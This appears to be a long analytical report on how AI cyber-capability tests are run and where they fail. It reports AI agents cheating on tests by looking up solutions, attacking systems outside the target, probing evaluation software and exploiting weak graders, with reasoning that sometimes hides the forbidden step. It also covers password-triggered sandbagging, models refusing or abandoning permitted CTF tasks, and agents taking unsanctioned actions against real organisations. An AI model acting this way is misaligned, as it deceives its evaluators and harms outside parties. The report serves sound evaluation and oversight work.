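*Reveree* (2026), a study of AI agents that reverse-engineer software, tested whether models had memorised public CTFs. The researchers gave each model only a challenge's description, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 still produced the complete flag for 7.4% of the challenges from picoCTF, a competition for school students, and at least four consecutive characters of the flag for 25.9%. GPT-5 also produced at least four consecutive characters for 25.9%, but no complete flags. These percentages would fit a set of 27 challenges, which would mean Opus recalled two complete flags. The partial matches are weaker evidence of memorisation, because flags often contain words related to the puzzle and a model might guess them.

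The same models recalled almost nothing from NYU CTF Bench, a set of university competition challenges from 2017 to 2023. However, a model that can't recall a flag may still remember how to solve the challenge. *CTFusion* (2026) compared results on that benchmark with results in live competitions. Most combinations of model and agent succeeded more than twice as often on the benchmark. Competition ratings suggest that the two sets of challenges were about equally hard, which points towards contamination, but the researchers couldn't separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty.

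*AICrypto* (2025) included 150 cryptography CTF challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85 than on the other 65. Perhaps the models hadn't learned from the solutions, or perhaps the challenges with published solutions were harder. A public solution doesn't prove that a score is inflated, so evaluators need to check their own tasks.

The best way to check whether a model had already seen the test tasks is to give it fresh ones. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of AI penetration testing (attacks that a system's owner has authorised), describes how the company XBOW commissioned original challenges and kept them confidential until release, after which that protection weakens. Fresh tasks should also be as difficult as the old ones, ideally measured by how long people take to solve them. Otherwise a lower score could mean either that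 the model had seen the old tasks or that the new ones are harder, as happened when OpenAI rebuilt ExploitBench with recent vulnerabilities.

A score can be fair even when the model relied on memory. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at CVE-Bench, a benchmark of publicly known vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key, apparently from memory, that neither the instructions nor its tools had revealed. The human grader and both AI graders were unsure whether this broke the rules. An attacker using the model against the same unrepaired software would benefit from the same memory, so the success is fair evidence that the model can exploit known flaws, though poor evidence that it could attack software it had never seen.

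### Cheating in AISI's cyber tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules, and the model takes it to reach the goal by an unintended route. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI found such attempts in all of its cyber capability evaluations, using an AI monitor that read the full record of each run. Staff tested the monitor against examples of cheating they had identified by hand.

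The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates for the five models in the analysis.

| Model | Runs with a detected cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI treats these figures as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases of cheating. It found no clear link between capability and cheating, and thinks training methods matter more. The models commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, or probed the evaluation software for the answer.

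The rates count attempts to cheat, many of which may have failed, so GPT-5.4's published scores aren't necessarily 14 points too high. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. The accuracy of the published scores therefore depends on that review.

After testers find the cheating, they still have to decide how to score it. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, solves 50 honestly, gets 14 flags by cheating and fails 36 times. Its success rate is 64% if the testers count the cheats as successes, 50% if they count them as failures, and 58% if they discard those attempts. Testers usually count them as failures, but this may make the score too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

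The choice of how to count cheating had a far larger effect on METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, 71 hours with attempts that involved cheating discarded, and over 270 hours with cheating counted as success. Discarding attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

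To find cheating, testers have to examine what the agent did, because asking the model is unreliable and its written reasoning helps only in some cases. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, though they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases.

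### How often does cheating succeed?

In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the results of searching its old test records for cheating. Agents had passed by cheating in at least 0.3% of attempts on the CTF set Cybench and at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench. This would change most scores only slightly, but a few cheats on the hardest tasks could still change a conclusion about what a model can do.

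On Cybench, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 looked up a solution online and one in which o3 did. This differs from contamination in training, because an agent with internet access can find an answer posted after its training ended. Fresh tasks therefore don't help for long if people post solutions to them. The test environment can also leak answers. CAISI discovered that agents had found a solution string accidentally left in a configuration file. Agents also often tried to guess Cybench flags, but never succeeded.

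Cutting off the internet would prevent some cheating, but it would also block access to documentation and software that a real attacker could use. CAISI now lets agents in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. AISI deliberately left internet access open in one cyber test, which led to agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026.

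Clear rules also make scores more comparable. CAISI had told agents on CVE-Bench not to look up "any additional information" about the vulnerability, though it considered downloading the target's source code legitimate. A model that obeyed could therefore score lower than an equally skilled model that ignored the rule. CAISI now explicitly allows agents to inspect the source code and forbids them to look up exploits or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

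### Weak graders and extra access

The 4.8% on CVE-Bench came from a weakness in the grader. Agents were supposed to use a particular vulnerability to cause an effect, such as making a server stop responding. The grader checked only for the effect, so some models passed by overwhelming the server with a generic attack. Several models found the same loopholes. CAISI now tells agents that a pass without the specified vulnerability counts as a failure, so a person or another program has to check how the agent passed.

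*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes passes that an agent gets by exploiting the grader from other unearned passes, such as those where the grader is too weak to notice that the work is incomplete. Evaluators should remove both kinds from a capability score, but only passes gained by exploiting the grader are evidence about the model's willingness to cheat.

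A grader can also be too strict. Mohl and colleagues found that CORE-Bench, a test of whether models can reproduce scientific results, marked "light blue" wrong when the expected answer was "blue". Checking for an exact flag mostly avoids this problem. Some of CVE-Bench's criteria are much vaguer, such as changing a database "as much as possible".

A setup error can give an agent more starting access than the designers intended and let it skip part of the attack, as happened on AISI's Zero Energy range. Testers can catch this by logging in as the agent and checking their access against the design. After fixing the error, they should rerun the test, because they can't tell from the old runs how the agent would have handled the steps it skipped.

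### Refusals and giving up

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* shows how refusals can distort a result. AISI gave nine unnamed models ten attempts at each of 71 CTFs, which produced 6,390 transcripts. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of B4's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually submitted the apology as a flag, and the grader marked each one as a wrong answer. B4 used the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

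If a model succeeds in a share s of all attempts and refuses in a share r, its success rate without refusals would be between s and s + r, assuming that refusals are the only fault. For example, a model that succeeds in 28% of attempts and refuses in 30% could have a true rate between 28% and 58%. If the refused tasks are no harder than the others, the best estimate is s/(1 − r), which is 40% in this example.

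Which attempts the model refuses also matters. With ten attempts per task and refusals scattered at random, each task would still get about seven real attempts, but if the model always refuses the same tasks, it never tries them. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks B4 hadn't attempted.

Some refusals are harder to spot. Three other models in the study often stopped working after an initial effort, then declared the task impossible or asked the user for help. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem on Cybench in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. They read some failed attempts after seeing an unexpectedly low score, and found an agent declining important steps as "too dangerous" or stopping halfway. A keyword search caught only some of the refusals, because different models phrased them differently.

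Giving up is harder to classify than refusing. A model that abandons a difficult task may lack persistence, which is a real weakness in an autonomous agent. But a short instruction to continue might have kept it working, and an attacker could easily supply one. Testers can rerun some of the abandoned attempts with such an instruction to see how many succeed.

### Broken tasks, weak tools and early cut-offs

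A task that no model solves may be very hard or may be broken. In the international exercise, Seah and colleagues tested models E and F on 79 CTFs from a public set. The instructions for one task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, which both models failed every time, the agent couldn't download a file that the testers could open in an ordinary browser.

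The researchers found signs of such faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The faults may not have caused all those failures, since the agents could still have solved the tasks in other ways. Testers would have to fix the faults and rerun the tasks to measure the effect. Before testing, a person should solve each task from inside the agent's environment, because a solution that works on the designer's computer may not work there.

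When an agent has poor tools, it can seem to have failed because its token budget was too small. When the researchers removed one of the agents' main tools, both models usually found a workaround, but their success rates fell. On the public set, Model E used about 13 times as many tokens as before, and Model F about 120 times as many. Under a tight cap, the record would show that an agent ran out of tokens, although the underlying problem was the missing tool.

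An agent that reaches its token limit may not need a higher one. On Cybench, Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, yet doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference. It often repeated the same action or restated a plan that had already failed. Testers should look at what the agent was doing just before the cut-off and rerun a sample with a higher limit to see whether the score changes.

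### How reliable is transcript review?

Most of these checks depend on transcripts, and reviewers have to choose which to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest picking those likely to reveal a fault, such as unusually quick successes, attempts that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easier ones. Reviewers also need a random sample to estimate how common a fault is.

If a share r of transcripts contains a fault and a reviewer notices a share s of those faults, the chance of reading n transcripts and finding nothing is

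(1 − r × s)^n

Mohl and colleagues assume that human graders notice 80% of faults and AI scanners 50%. On those assumptions, finding no faults in about 75 human-reviewed transcripts, or in about 120 scanned ones, is enough to conclude that fewer than 5% of transcripts contain one. If 5% did contain a fault, a human grader would find none in 75 transcripts only about 5% of the time.

One set of experiments compared scanners based on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with human graders. The GPT-5.4 scanner caught 74% of the tool failures that the graders had identified and correctly passed 89% of the other transcripts. The Sonnet scanner caught only 17% of the failures. If 50 of 1,000 transcripts contained a tool failure, even the GPT-5.4 scanner would flag about 37 of them along with about 105 transcripts without one, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

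Scanners are especially error-prone on cyber tasks, because finding hidden information is often the point. The scanners flagged almost every CVE-Bench transcript as a possible leak of the answer. CAISI found that its AI reviewers became much more reliable when it gave them the intended solution. Scanners are therefore useful for choosing which transcripts people should read, but they can't yet replace human review.

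### Deliberate underperformance

Transcript review can fail completely if a model hides its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could detect it. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on some tests unless a password was present. The other three performed normally but had odd behaviors intended to mislead the investigators.

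The investigators first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and their internal activity and to try different prompts. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This helped them find the sandbagger they had missed, but they still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than guessing.

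Training was much better at removing the underperformance. A single correct example from the relevant test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been. This may not matter much for a capability test, because the higher score is the useful one whatever caused it.

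AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that correct examples to train a model on are hard to produce for open-ended tasks. For a long cyber range, an example might have to be a record of an entire successful attack. Testers with only black-box access can't train the model at all, and they currently have no reliable alternative.

The researchers trained the behaviour directly into one older open-weight model, as a dishonest developer might, so the experiment doesn't show that current models sandbag on cyber tests. A model that sandbagged without being trained to might reveal this in its written reasoning, or might resist training better than these models did. The study also had only one team of investigators, so it can't provide a general detection rate. Refusals and broken tasks are much better documented, and testers should rule them out first when a score is surprisingly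 low.

### Stating the assumptions

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the inability argument, which is the argument for releasing a model because it failed the test tasks.

- **Threat modelling.** The evaluators have considered all the relevant ways in which the model could cause harm.
- **Valid test tasks.** A model that fails these tasks couldn't carry out the dangerous activity by some other route.
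- **Adequate elicitation.** The evaluators have drawn out the abilities that a misuser could draw out.

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, although well-resourced attackers make this harder. They don't see how anyone could currently justify them for harm by an AI acting on its own. They want developers to publish their assumptions and reasons for outside experts to review. Where the reasons are inadequate, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the tests, and regulators could stop development.

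Suppose a developer had cited B4's CTF score from AISI's tests as evidence that the model couldn't help with cyberattacks. The elicitation assumption would fail, because B4 refused in about 30% of its attempts. The argument would still fail without the refusals, because a criminal could use a model to write phishing messages even if it couldn't solve a single CTF. The first two assumptions would therefore also fail, unless the developer limited the claim to the kinds of attack that the tasks represent. AISI limited its own claim as Barnett and Thiergart recommend.

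The same case shows that a useful declaration of an assumption also has to describe the evidence behind it, such as how many transcripts people read and how many contained a refusal. Before anyone read the transcripts, AISI could have honestly stated that its elicitation was adequate, since B4 had suitable tools, a budget of 2.5 million tokens and ten attempts at each task. None of those settings would have revealed the refusals.

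The three assumptions also protect only against scores that are too low, because Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with claims that a model is safe. Someone who claims that a model is dangerous needs to justify different assumptions, including that the model earned its passes, started with the intended access and hadn't memorised the answers. METR set a good example of openness about such an assumption by giving three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which let readers see how much the result depends on how cheating is treated.

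B4 offers less support for the proposal to stop development. Its refusals were easy to find once someone looked, and the obvious response was to withdraw the claim until testers could run a version that didn't refuse. Stopping development would make more sense if a developer kept relying on the claim without fixing the test, or if the possible harm was so severe that the uncertainty was unacceptable.

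## How much expertise does the work require?

In an appendix table entry, Thurnherr and colleagues rate the skill needed to develop a black-box test for cyber misuse as medium. Most of their memo is about whether government institutes, AI companies or independent evaluators should develop a given test, and the meaning of "medium" depends on how they use the rating to answer that question.

### How the Oxford memo sorts tests

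Thurnherr and colleagues published the memo in January 2025, after a workshop on the subject. They describe four ways to develop a test. A government institute can build the test alone, build it with experts it hires, or fund an independent organisation to build it. An AI company can also build its own test.

The choice depends on several criteria. Four concern the risk: how rare and specialised the necessary expertise is, whether the work needs classified information, how urgently anyone needs the test, and how important it is that the developer has good reasons to prevent the harm. Another four concern the method: how much access to the model the developer needs, what the test costs to build, what technical skill it takes, and how easily an outsider could check that it works. (The authors count nine criteria, but their list numbers only eight.)

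They use the criteria to decide first which organisations could develop the test at all, and then which of those would be best. That organisation should work quickly and be independent enough for the stakes. If the organisation's interests conflict with the public's, a public body should be able to tell when the test doesn't work.

The appendix applies this to three examples.

| | Biology: detailed weapons instructions | Biology: help using public information | Cyber misuse |
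|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Near-white-box tests with elicitation | Human uplift studies | Black-box adversarial tests |
| Skill specificity | High | High | Medium |
| Information | Classified | Low sensitivity | Medium sensitivity |
| Model access needed for development | Extensive | None, but subject expertise | None, but subject expertise |
| Possible harm | High | Large | Large |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | High | High |
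| Standardisation | Low | Medium | Low |
| Who should develop it | Government institutes | Funded third parties, possibly AI companies too | Funded third parties, possibly AI companies too |

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend assigning only the biological test that needs classified information and extensive access to government. For the other two tests, they recommend that public bodies fund several third parties and possibly require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

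The medium skill rating has little effect on this recommendation, because the uplift study gets the same one with a high rating. The other reasons for it seem to matter more. Most of the information needed for cyber tests isn't classified, and security expertise already exists both inside and outside government. A developer also doesn't need extensive access to a model (the table lists the requirement as none). High uncertainty about how attacks might happen is another reason to pay several groups, since they may think of different threats.

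The rating is the authors' judgement. They give no numerical scale and no example of a person whose skill would count as medium, and they note that authorship doesn't imply agreement with every point. They use "skill specificity" to mean both how rare and how advanced an expertise is. Some skills are hard to learn but fairly easy to hire for, which may explain why cyber gets a lower rating than biology. The authors think few people are proficient at developing biosecurity tests, whereas computer security is an established profession.

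The rating also covers only development. It doesn't mean that anyone with medium skill could run a cyber test or interpret the result.

### The skills behind published tests

Thurnherr and colleagues rate development as a single job, but published accounts of cyber testing describe several jobs, and few people could do all of them well. The table shows roughly how the work is divided.

| Stage | What a good general security engineer can usually do | What needs a specialist |
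|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Describe common attacks from public reports | Judge what particular criminal groups or states could do |
| Building single tasks | Turn a known flaw into a working CTF | Write original tasks that challenge an expert |
| Building ranges | Set up the machines, firewalls and monitoring | Design a realistic network that is hard to attack |
| Timing human experts | Organise the sessions | Attempt the hardest tasks |
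| Elicitation | Run a standard agent with documented tools | Improve the agent, or train the model further |
| Statistics | Report counts and simple intervals | Analyse attempts grouped by task and model |
| Reading transcripts | Find refusals, error messages and obvious shortcuts | Explain why an attack stalled or how an unexpected one worked |
| Secure operation | Follow an established set-up | Design one that a capable model can't break out of |

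Threat modelling requires knowledge of attackers as well as computers. The AI Security Institute reported in 2024 that detailed work often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors and specific routes to harm, and that evaluators can't translate test results into risks without it. Public incident reports are probably enough to model a common ransomware attack. For other threats, evaluators may lack data rather than skill. For example, an equally skilled outsider wouldn't have had the catalogue of real cases that Google DeepMind's team got from Google's threat analysts.

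Testers can't safely ask a model to cause large-scale damage, so they give it a less harmful task instead. A specialist who understands the threat also has to confirm that a model's success on the safer task is good evidence that it could do the dangerous one.

Building a range is partly ordinary engineering. Ghanem explains that AISI runs many virtual machines on its own powerful servers because the container software used for most CTFs works poorly with Windows and with realistic monitoring. The builders also have to divide the network with firewalls, install defensive tools as a real company would, and perhaps emulate an industrial controller. An experienced systems engineer could do much of this.

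Making the network coherent is harder. On a real company network, a document on one machine may contain information about another part of the system, and an intruder may follow several leads that go nowhere. Ghanem thinks that tools which generate ranges automatically tend to lose these connections, because they combine separate weaknesses from a stock list. Existing ranges weren't a good fit either, because most were designed to train people or test older kinds of AI, and they often restricted what the player could do. Ghanem suspects that few people have built better ones because those with the right skills are busy defending real networks.

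The AI Security Institute (AISI) has relied on outside specialists for its harder tests. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security company SpecterOps, includes AISI's thanks to the company for designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks. SpecterOps says the designers base their scenarios on the attacks of this kind that they carry out in real client environments. The Decoder reported that two other security companies helped AISI with its advanced single tasks. AISI consulted the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber defence, for its newest ranges.

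AISI had many skilled staff. By October 2024, it considered its evaluation team one of the largest of its kind in the world. The following month, it reported that its test suites, which covered biology, chemistry and other risks as well as cyber, had taken thousands of hours to build. If a team like that still needs outside attack specialists, a difficult cyber range probably takes more than medium skill.

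To time human experts, testers have to decide whether participants may use the internet, how long they get, how to motivate them, and how much experience they should have. Finding the participants is the larger problem. AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks in its narrow suite. Timing five experts on six eight-hour tasks would take 240 hours of their time, or about six working weeks. A full offensive operation is much longer, and Irregular says it can take an expert weeks or months. Few testers could pay five specialists to spend two months each on the same simulated attack, so the times for the longest tasks will probably remain estimates.

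Elicitation depends more on knowledge of AI than of security. The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists methods such as writing better instructions, adjusting the model's settings, training it further, and building software around it. Testers will overestimate an agent's abilities if they score it on the same tasks they used to improve it, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

The AI company's staff have some of the relevant expertise. AISI asks for regular technical discussions with those most experienced in evaluating the model, including discussions of elicitation techniques and the company's own results. Without these discussions, an outside tester may do worse than an equally skilled person who has them.

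Software can do more of the statistical work. The UK AI Security Institute has released HiBayES, a tool that analyses grouped results, such as repeated attempts at the same tasks, but someone still has to recognise that the results are grouped.

Transcripts take much longer to understand. AISI's *Transect* (2026), which introduces the institute's tool for reviewing them, says that reconstructing a long run can take significant time and subject expertise. The accompanying paper, by Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), demonstrates the tool on an AI research task that generated almost 13 million tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 16 working weeks to read all of it.

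AI models can label and summarise such a record, but Pilditch and colleagues point out that evaluators can do this analysis in many ways, which makes the result harder to reproduce. Transect lets a reviewer trace each label to the part of the transcript it is based on. The reviewer still must know the subject well enough to judge whether the label is right. For example, AISI's staff needed that knowledge to see that Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower was weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

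Running the tests securely has also become specialised work. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several of the institute's teams worked on new controls, with support from the NCSC, after agents in a cyber test acted against real people and organisations. An engineer can follow a good set-up without being able to design one, but whoever designs it now has to contain models that can break into company networks.

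### Does "medium" still fit in 2026?

Simple tests have become easier to build and run. The UK AI Security Institute has released Inspect, a framework for running evaluations, along with dozens of ready-made tests, a toolkit for isolating agents from other systems, and parts of its own research software. An engineer who wants to turn a known flaw into a scored task can reuse most of the supporting software.

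Even ranges don't always need an expert to design each one. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that assembled simulated company networks from publicly known flaws. The agents tested 239 flaws separately and recorded what access each gave an attacker. They used these records to find flaws that might work in sequence, which produced 1,840 candidate networks. The agents then attacked every candidate from end to end, and the researchers kept the 1,148 in which the attack succeeded. Setting up a candidate and checking it for the first time took 16.2 minutes on average, so doing this for all 1,840 one after another would take about three weeks.

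The collection contains 287 attack sequences, each placed in four networks of different sizes, so it is less varied than its size suggests. In 146 of 150 sampled networks, the flaw behaved as it did in the original software. The networks were also hard enough to be informative. Among runs in which a frontier agent got past the first vulnerable machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the attack.

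However, this method probably can't produce the hardest kind of range. A network qualified only if an agent using the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, given records of how each flaw had worked before, could complete the attack within an hour. This would tend to exclude longer or more difficult attacks. The networks also combine separate known flaws, an approach that Ghanem thought would lose the connections found in a real company. Other people had already built the working copies of those flaws. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that automation can speed up creating ranges but not replace expert design, and that people still need to review how realistic the ranges are.

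Stronger models have made it harder to build a test that challenges them. A designer who plants one route through a network can follow it to check that the range works, and knows roughly what a successful attack will look like. Zero Energy has no planted route, so its designers had to try to close every easy way in, much as a company's defenders do. The models found attack paths that the AI Security Institute hadn't intentionally placed. Experts had spent five months on the range, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*.

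Unplanned routes are a problem for simpler ranges too. Jiang and colleagues know that at least one attack works in each of their networks, but they don't rule out others. If an agent finds a shorter route, someone has to decide whether the agent showed more skill than the designer expected or skipped what the test was meant to measure.

Specialists also struggle to predict which tasks will be difficult for a model. Irregular's FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and groups its 226 challenges by predicted difficulty.

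| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well on the easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on the hard ones than on the medium ones. Some of this could be chance, since Irregular doesn't say how many challenges were in each group. But the difficulty labels don't form a reliable scale from "easy" to "hard", and a report that relied on them could mislead readers about how far a model had advanced.

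Judging a success on such a test also takes expertise. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine (the part that runs the code in web pages) and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off one of the browser's main protections, so the same attack wouldn't fully compromise a browser in its usual configuration. The automatic result is a pass either way. It takes a specialist to recognize that the pass represents only part of a real attack, and to get the flaw reported to the software's makers.

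A single expertise rating for all black-box cyber tests is no longer very informative. "Medium" was probably fair for building capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges in early 2025. It may now be too high for packaging known flaws, because engineers can reuse so many tools, but it seems too low for building a cyber range that can challenge the best models of late 2026.

The memo's assumption about model access may matter more to its recommendation than the skill rating. A developer can build a range without using an AI model, but can only reliably find out how hard it is for current models by testing them on it. A third party that can't test unreleased models could spend months on a range that the next release solves on its first attempt. Thurnherr and colleagues also recognise that developers of misuse tests need deeper access if the model will be open-weight.

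AISI developed its harder tests jointly with specialist companies, whereas the memo suggests funding third parties to work independently on cyber tests. According to the memo, joint development offers specialised expertise, easier oversight and possible access to classified information, but it costs more and requires more coordination. That seems worthwhile for a small number of difficult ranges. Grants seem better suited to cheaper tasks and new methods, where it helps to have many groups trying different ideas. AISI has used this approach too, launching a bounty programme for new evaluations and agent software in November 2024.

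### Can the testers be independent?

AI companies have the expertise, models and money to develop good tests of their own products, but they also have an obvious interest in the results. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore say that if companies are required to develop tests, those tests should be verifiable, so that a public body could detect one that doesn't work.

Requiring companies to build tests saves the government some work, but the government still needs specialists. A program can usually check whether the agent in a cyber test found the flag or reached the database. But a company that wanted its model to look harmless could choose tasks that were slightly too hard or put little effort into elicitation, and every attempt would still be marked correctly. To detect this, the public body would need people who could judge whether the tasks represented the threat and whether the agent was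 any good.

Independent evaluators have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to keep them happy. Even one that takes no money from them may depend on them for access to models. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies share their private models voluntarily and that "you have to stay on their good side".

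Outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester's interests would bias it toward making a model look safer or more dangerous. Irregular, for example, worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra. Its report praises OpenAI's commitment to testing and security and doesn't state who paid for the work, but it also concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems. A security company may benefit from finding that models are dangerous, because this increases demand for its services.

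The same caution applies to SpecterOps, which describes its ranges as neutral while selling them to AI developers and governments alongside other security services. AISI's use of SpecterOps's work is better evidence of quality than the company's own description. The Oxford memo calls for milder caution. Two of its fifteen authors worked for Apollo Research and SecureBio, independent evaluators that might benefit from more public funding, and another worked at AISI. These connections don't weaken the case for funding third parties, but readers should know about them.

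Several of the memo's proposals would reduce the conflicts. Public funding would make evaluators less dependent on contracts with AI companies, and accreditation would give them standards to meet. Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that public bodies require companies to report on the tests they develop, giving the government a fuller version than the public, and to register some internal safety tests in advance. Registration would be particularly useful because a company couldn't then quietly drop a test that produced an unfavorable result.

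Similarly, before the AI Security Institute (AISI) receives a model, it documents its methods, its scoring and the kinds of claim it expects to make, and drafts the report. It does this partly to save time during the test, but the preparation also makes it harder to change the standard after seeing the result. AISI leaves the final instructions and agent settings open because they depend on the model.

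### What is in short supply?

Some testers told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. They often share a single connection to the model, which limits how much each can use it. Larger tests also use more computing power. These reports come from people who would benefit from more time and money, but the published testing periods for recent models also suggest that testers are getting less time.

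Rate limits can rule out a thorough test however skilled the testers are. In AISI's study of computing budgets, one model could use up to 17.75 billion tokens (71 tasks, five attempts at each, 50 million tokens per attempt). To use that full budget in three days, testers would need about 4 million tokens a minute, day and night.

There is also a minimum amount of human work. In 2024, the AI Security Institute estimated how long three levels of testing would take.

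- **Light:** automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- **Standard:** one to two weeks, including elicitation by hand and some expert testing.
- **Elevated:** several weeks of intensive expert work, possibly with human uplift studies, for a large jump in capability or a worrying earlier result.

By these estimates, AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 were barely enough for the light tests and not enough for the checks and the report. Preparation can shorten the process, but experts still need to investigate surprising results.

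Harder tests also cost more to prepare. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, based on serious unpublished flaws. Canal thought the responsible way to build it was to buy information about zero-days, which cost $50,000 to $100,000 each in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. At that price, twenty tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone built or ran them. One AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. That would save money, but it would mean testing a potentially dangerous model on other people's systems or software.

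Having few testers also makes testing easier to disrupt. Thurnherr and colleagues warned that government institutes could become a single point of failure, mainly because they might lose funding. In 2026, AISI lost some capacity for a different reason. After reporting the incident with its agents in August, it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations while it strengthened security, and it resumed most evaluation activity only around the start of October. The pause was sensible, but a country with several capable evaluators could have moved some of the urgent work elsewhere.

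Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training, because a misaligned model could already cause harm inside the company. Earlier testing could also ease the rush before release, since testers could adapt their agents and find broken tasks on an earlier version, then check what had changed in the final one. However, testers would need more staff time overall, and companies would have to share unfinished models.

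More money would pay for computing power and zero-days, and could eventually draw more security specialists into testing, but it wouldn't give evaluators more time with an unreleased model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access for third parties, which would at least spare each small evaluator from bargaining with a much larger company. But AISI depends on the companies' goodwill for its own access, so for now it would have little leverage.

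## What is sensitive about the work, and how are tests contained?

Thurnherr and colleagues rated the knowledge needed to build a black-box cyber test as medium in sensitivity. But a test can also produce sensitive material, such as a record of a successful attack. In 2026, several tests harmed or threatened organisations that were not involved in them. Harm can come from four sources, and evaluators handle each differently.

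| Source of harm | Who usually sees it | What evaluators publish | What outside readers lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified or private threat information | Cleared officials, or the company that collected it | Broad types of attack and attacker | A way to check that the test resembles the real threat |
| Unpublished tasks and solutions | The people who build and run the test | Scores, difficulty levels, general descriptions | The chance to repeat the test or notice a faulty task |
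| Records of successful attacks or bypasses | The tester and the model's developer, plus invited reviewers after an incident | Summaries and extracts, occasionally a redacted transcript | An independent view of what the model did and why |
| The running test | The testing team and its security staff | The general set-up, and a report if something goes badly wrong | Knowledge of near misses |

### Threat information and unpublished tasks

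Much of the threat information isn't sensitive, because public reports already describe how common attacks work. When the information isn't public, readers have to take more on trust. For example, the AI Security Institute (AISI) built ranges with advice from the NCSC. Someone who doesn't know what the NCSC knows about real intrusions can't fully judge how well those ranges represent them.

Evaluators keep tasks private mainly so that models can't learn the answers. But the paper and code for ExploitGym, a benchmark in which models exploit software flaws, are public. When OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised internet access during a test in July 2026, some of them read both, and most ended up getting correct answers by cheating. If a task contains an unrepaired flaw, secrecy also protects the people who use the software.

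The drawback of keeping tasks private is that outsiders can't check them for mistakes. Publishing tasks once they stop being useful would be a reasonable compromise, as long as the security flaws in them have been public for some time.

### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

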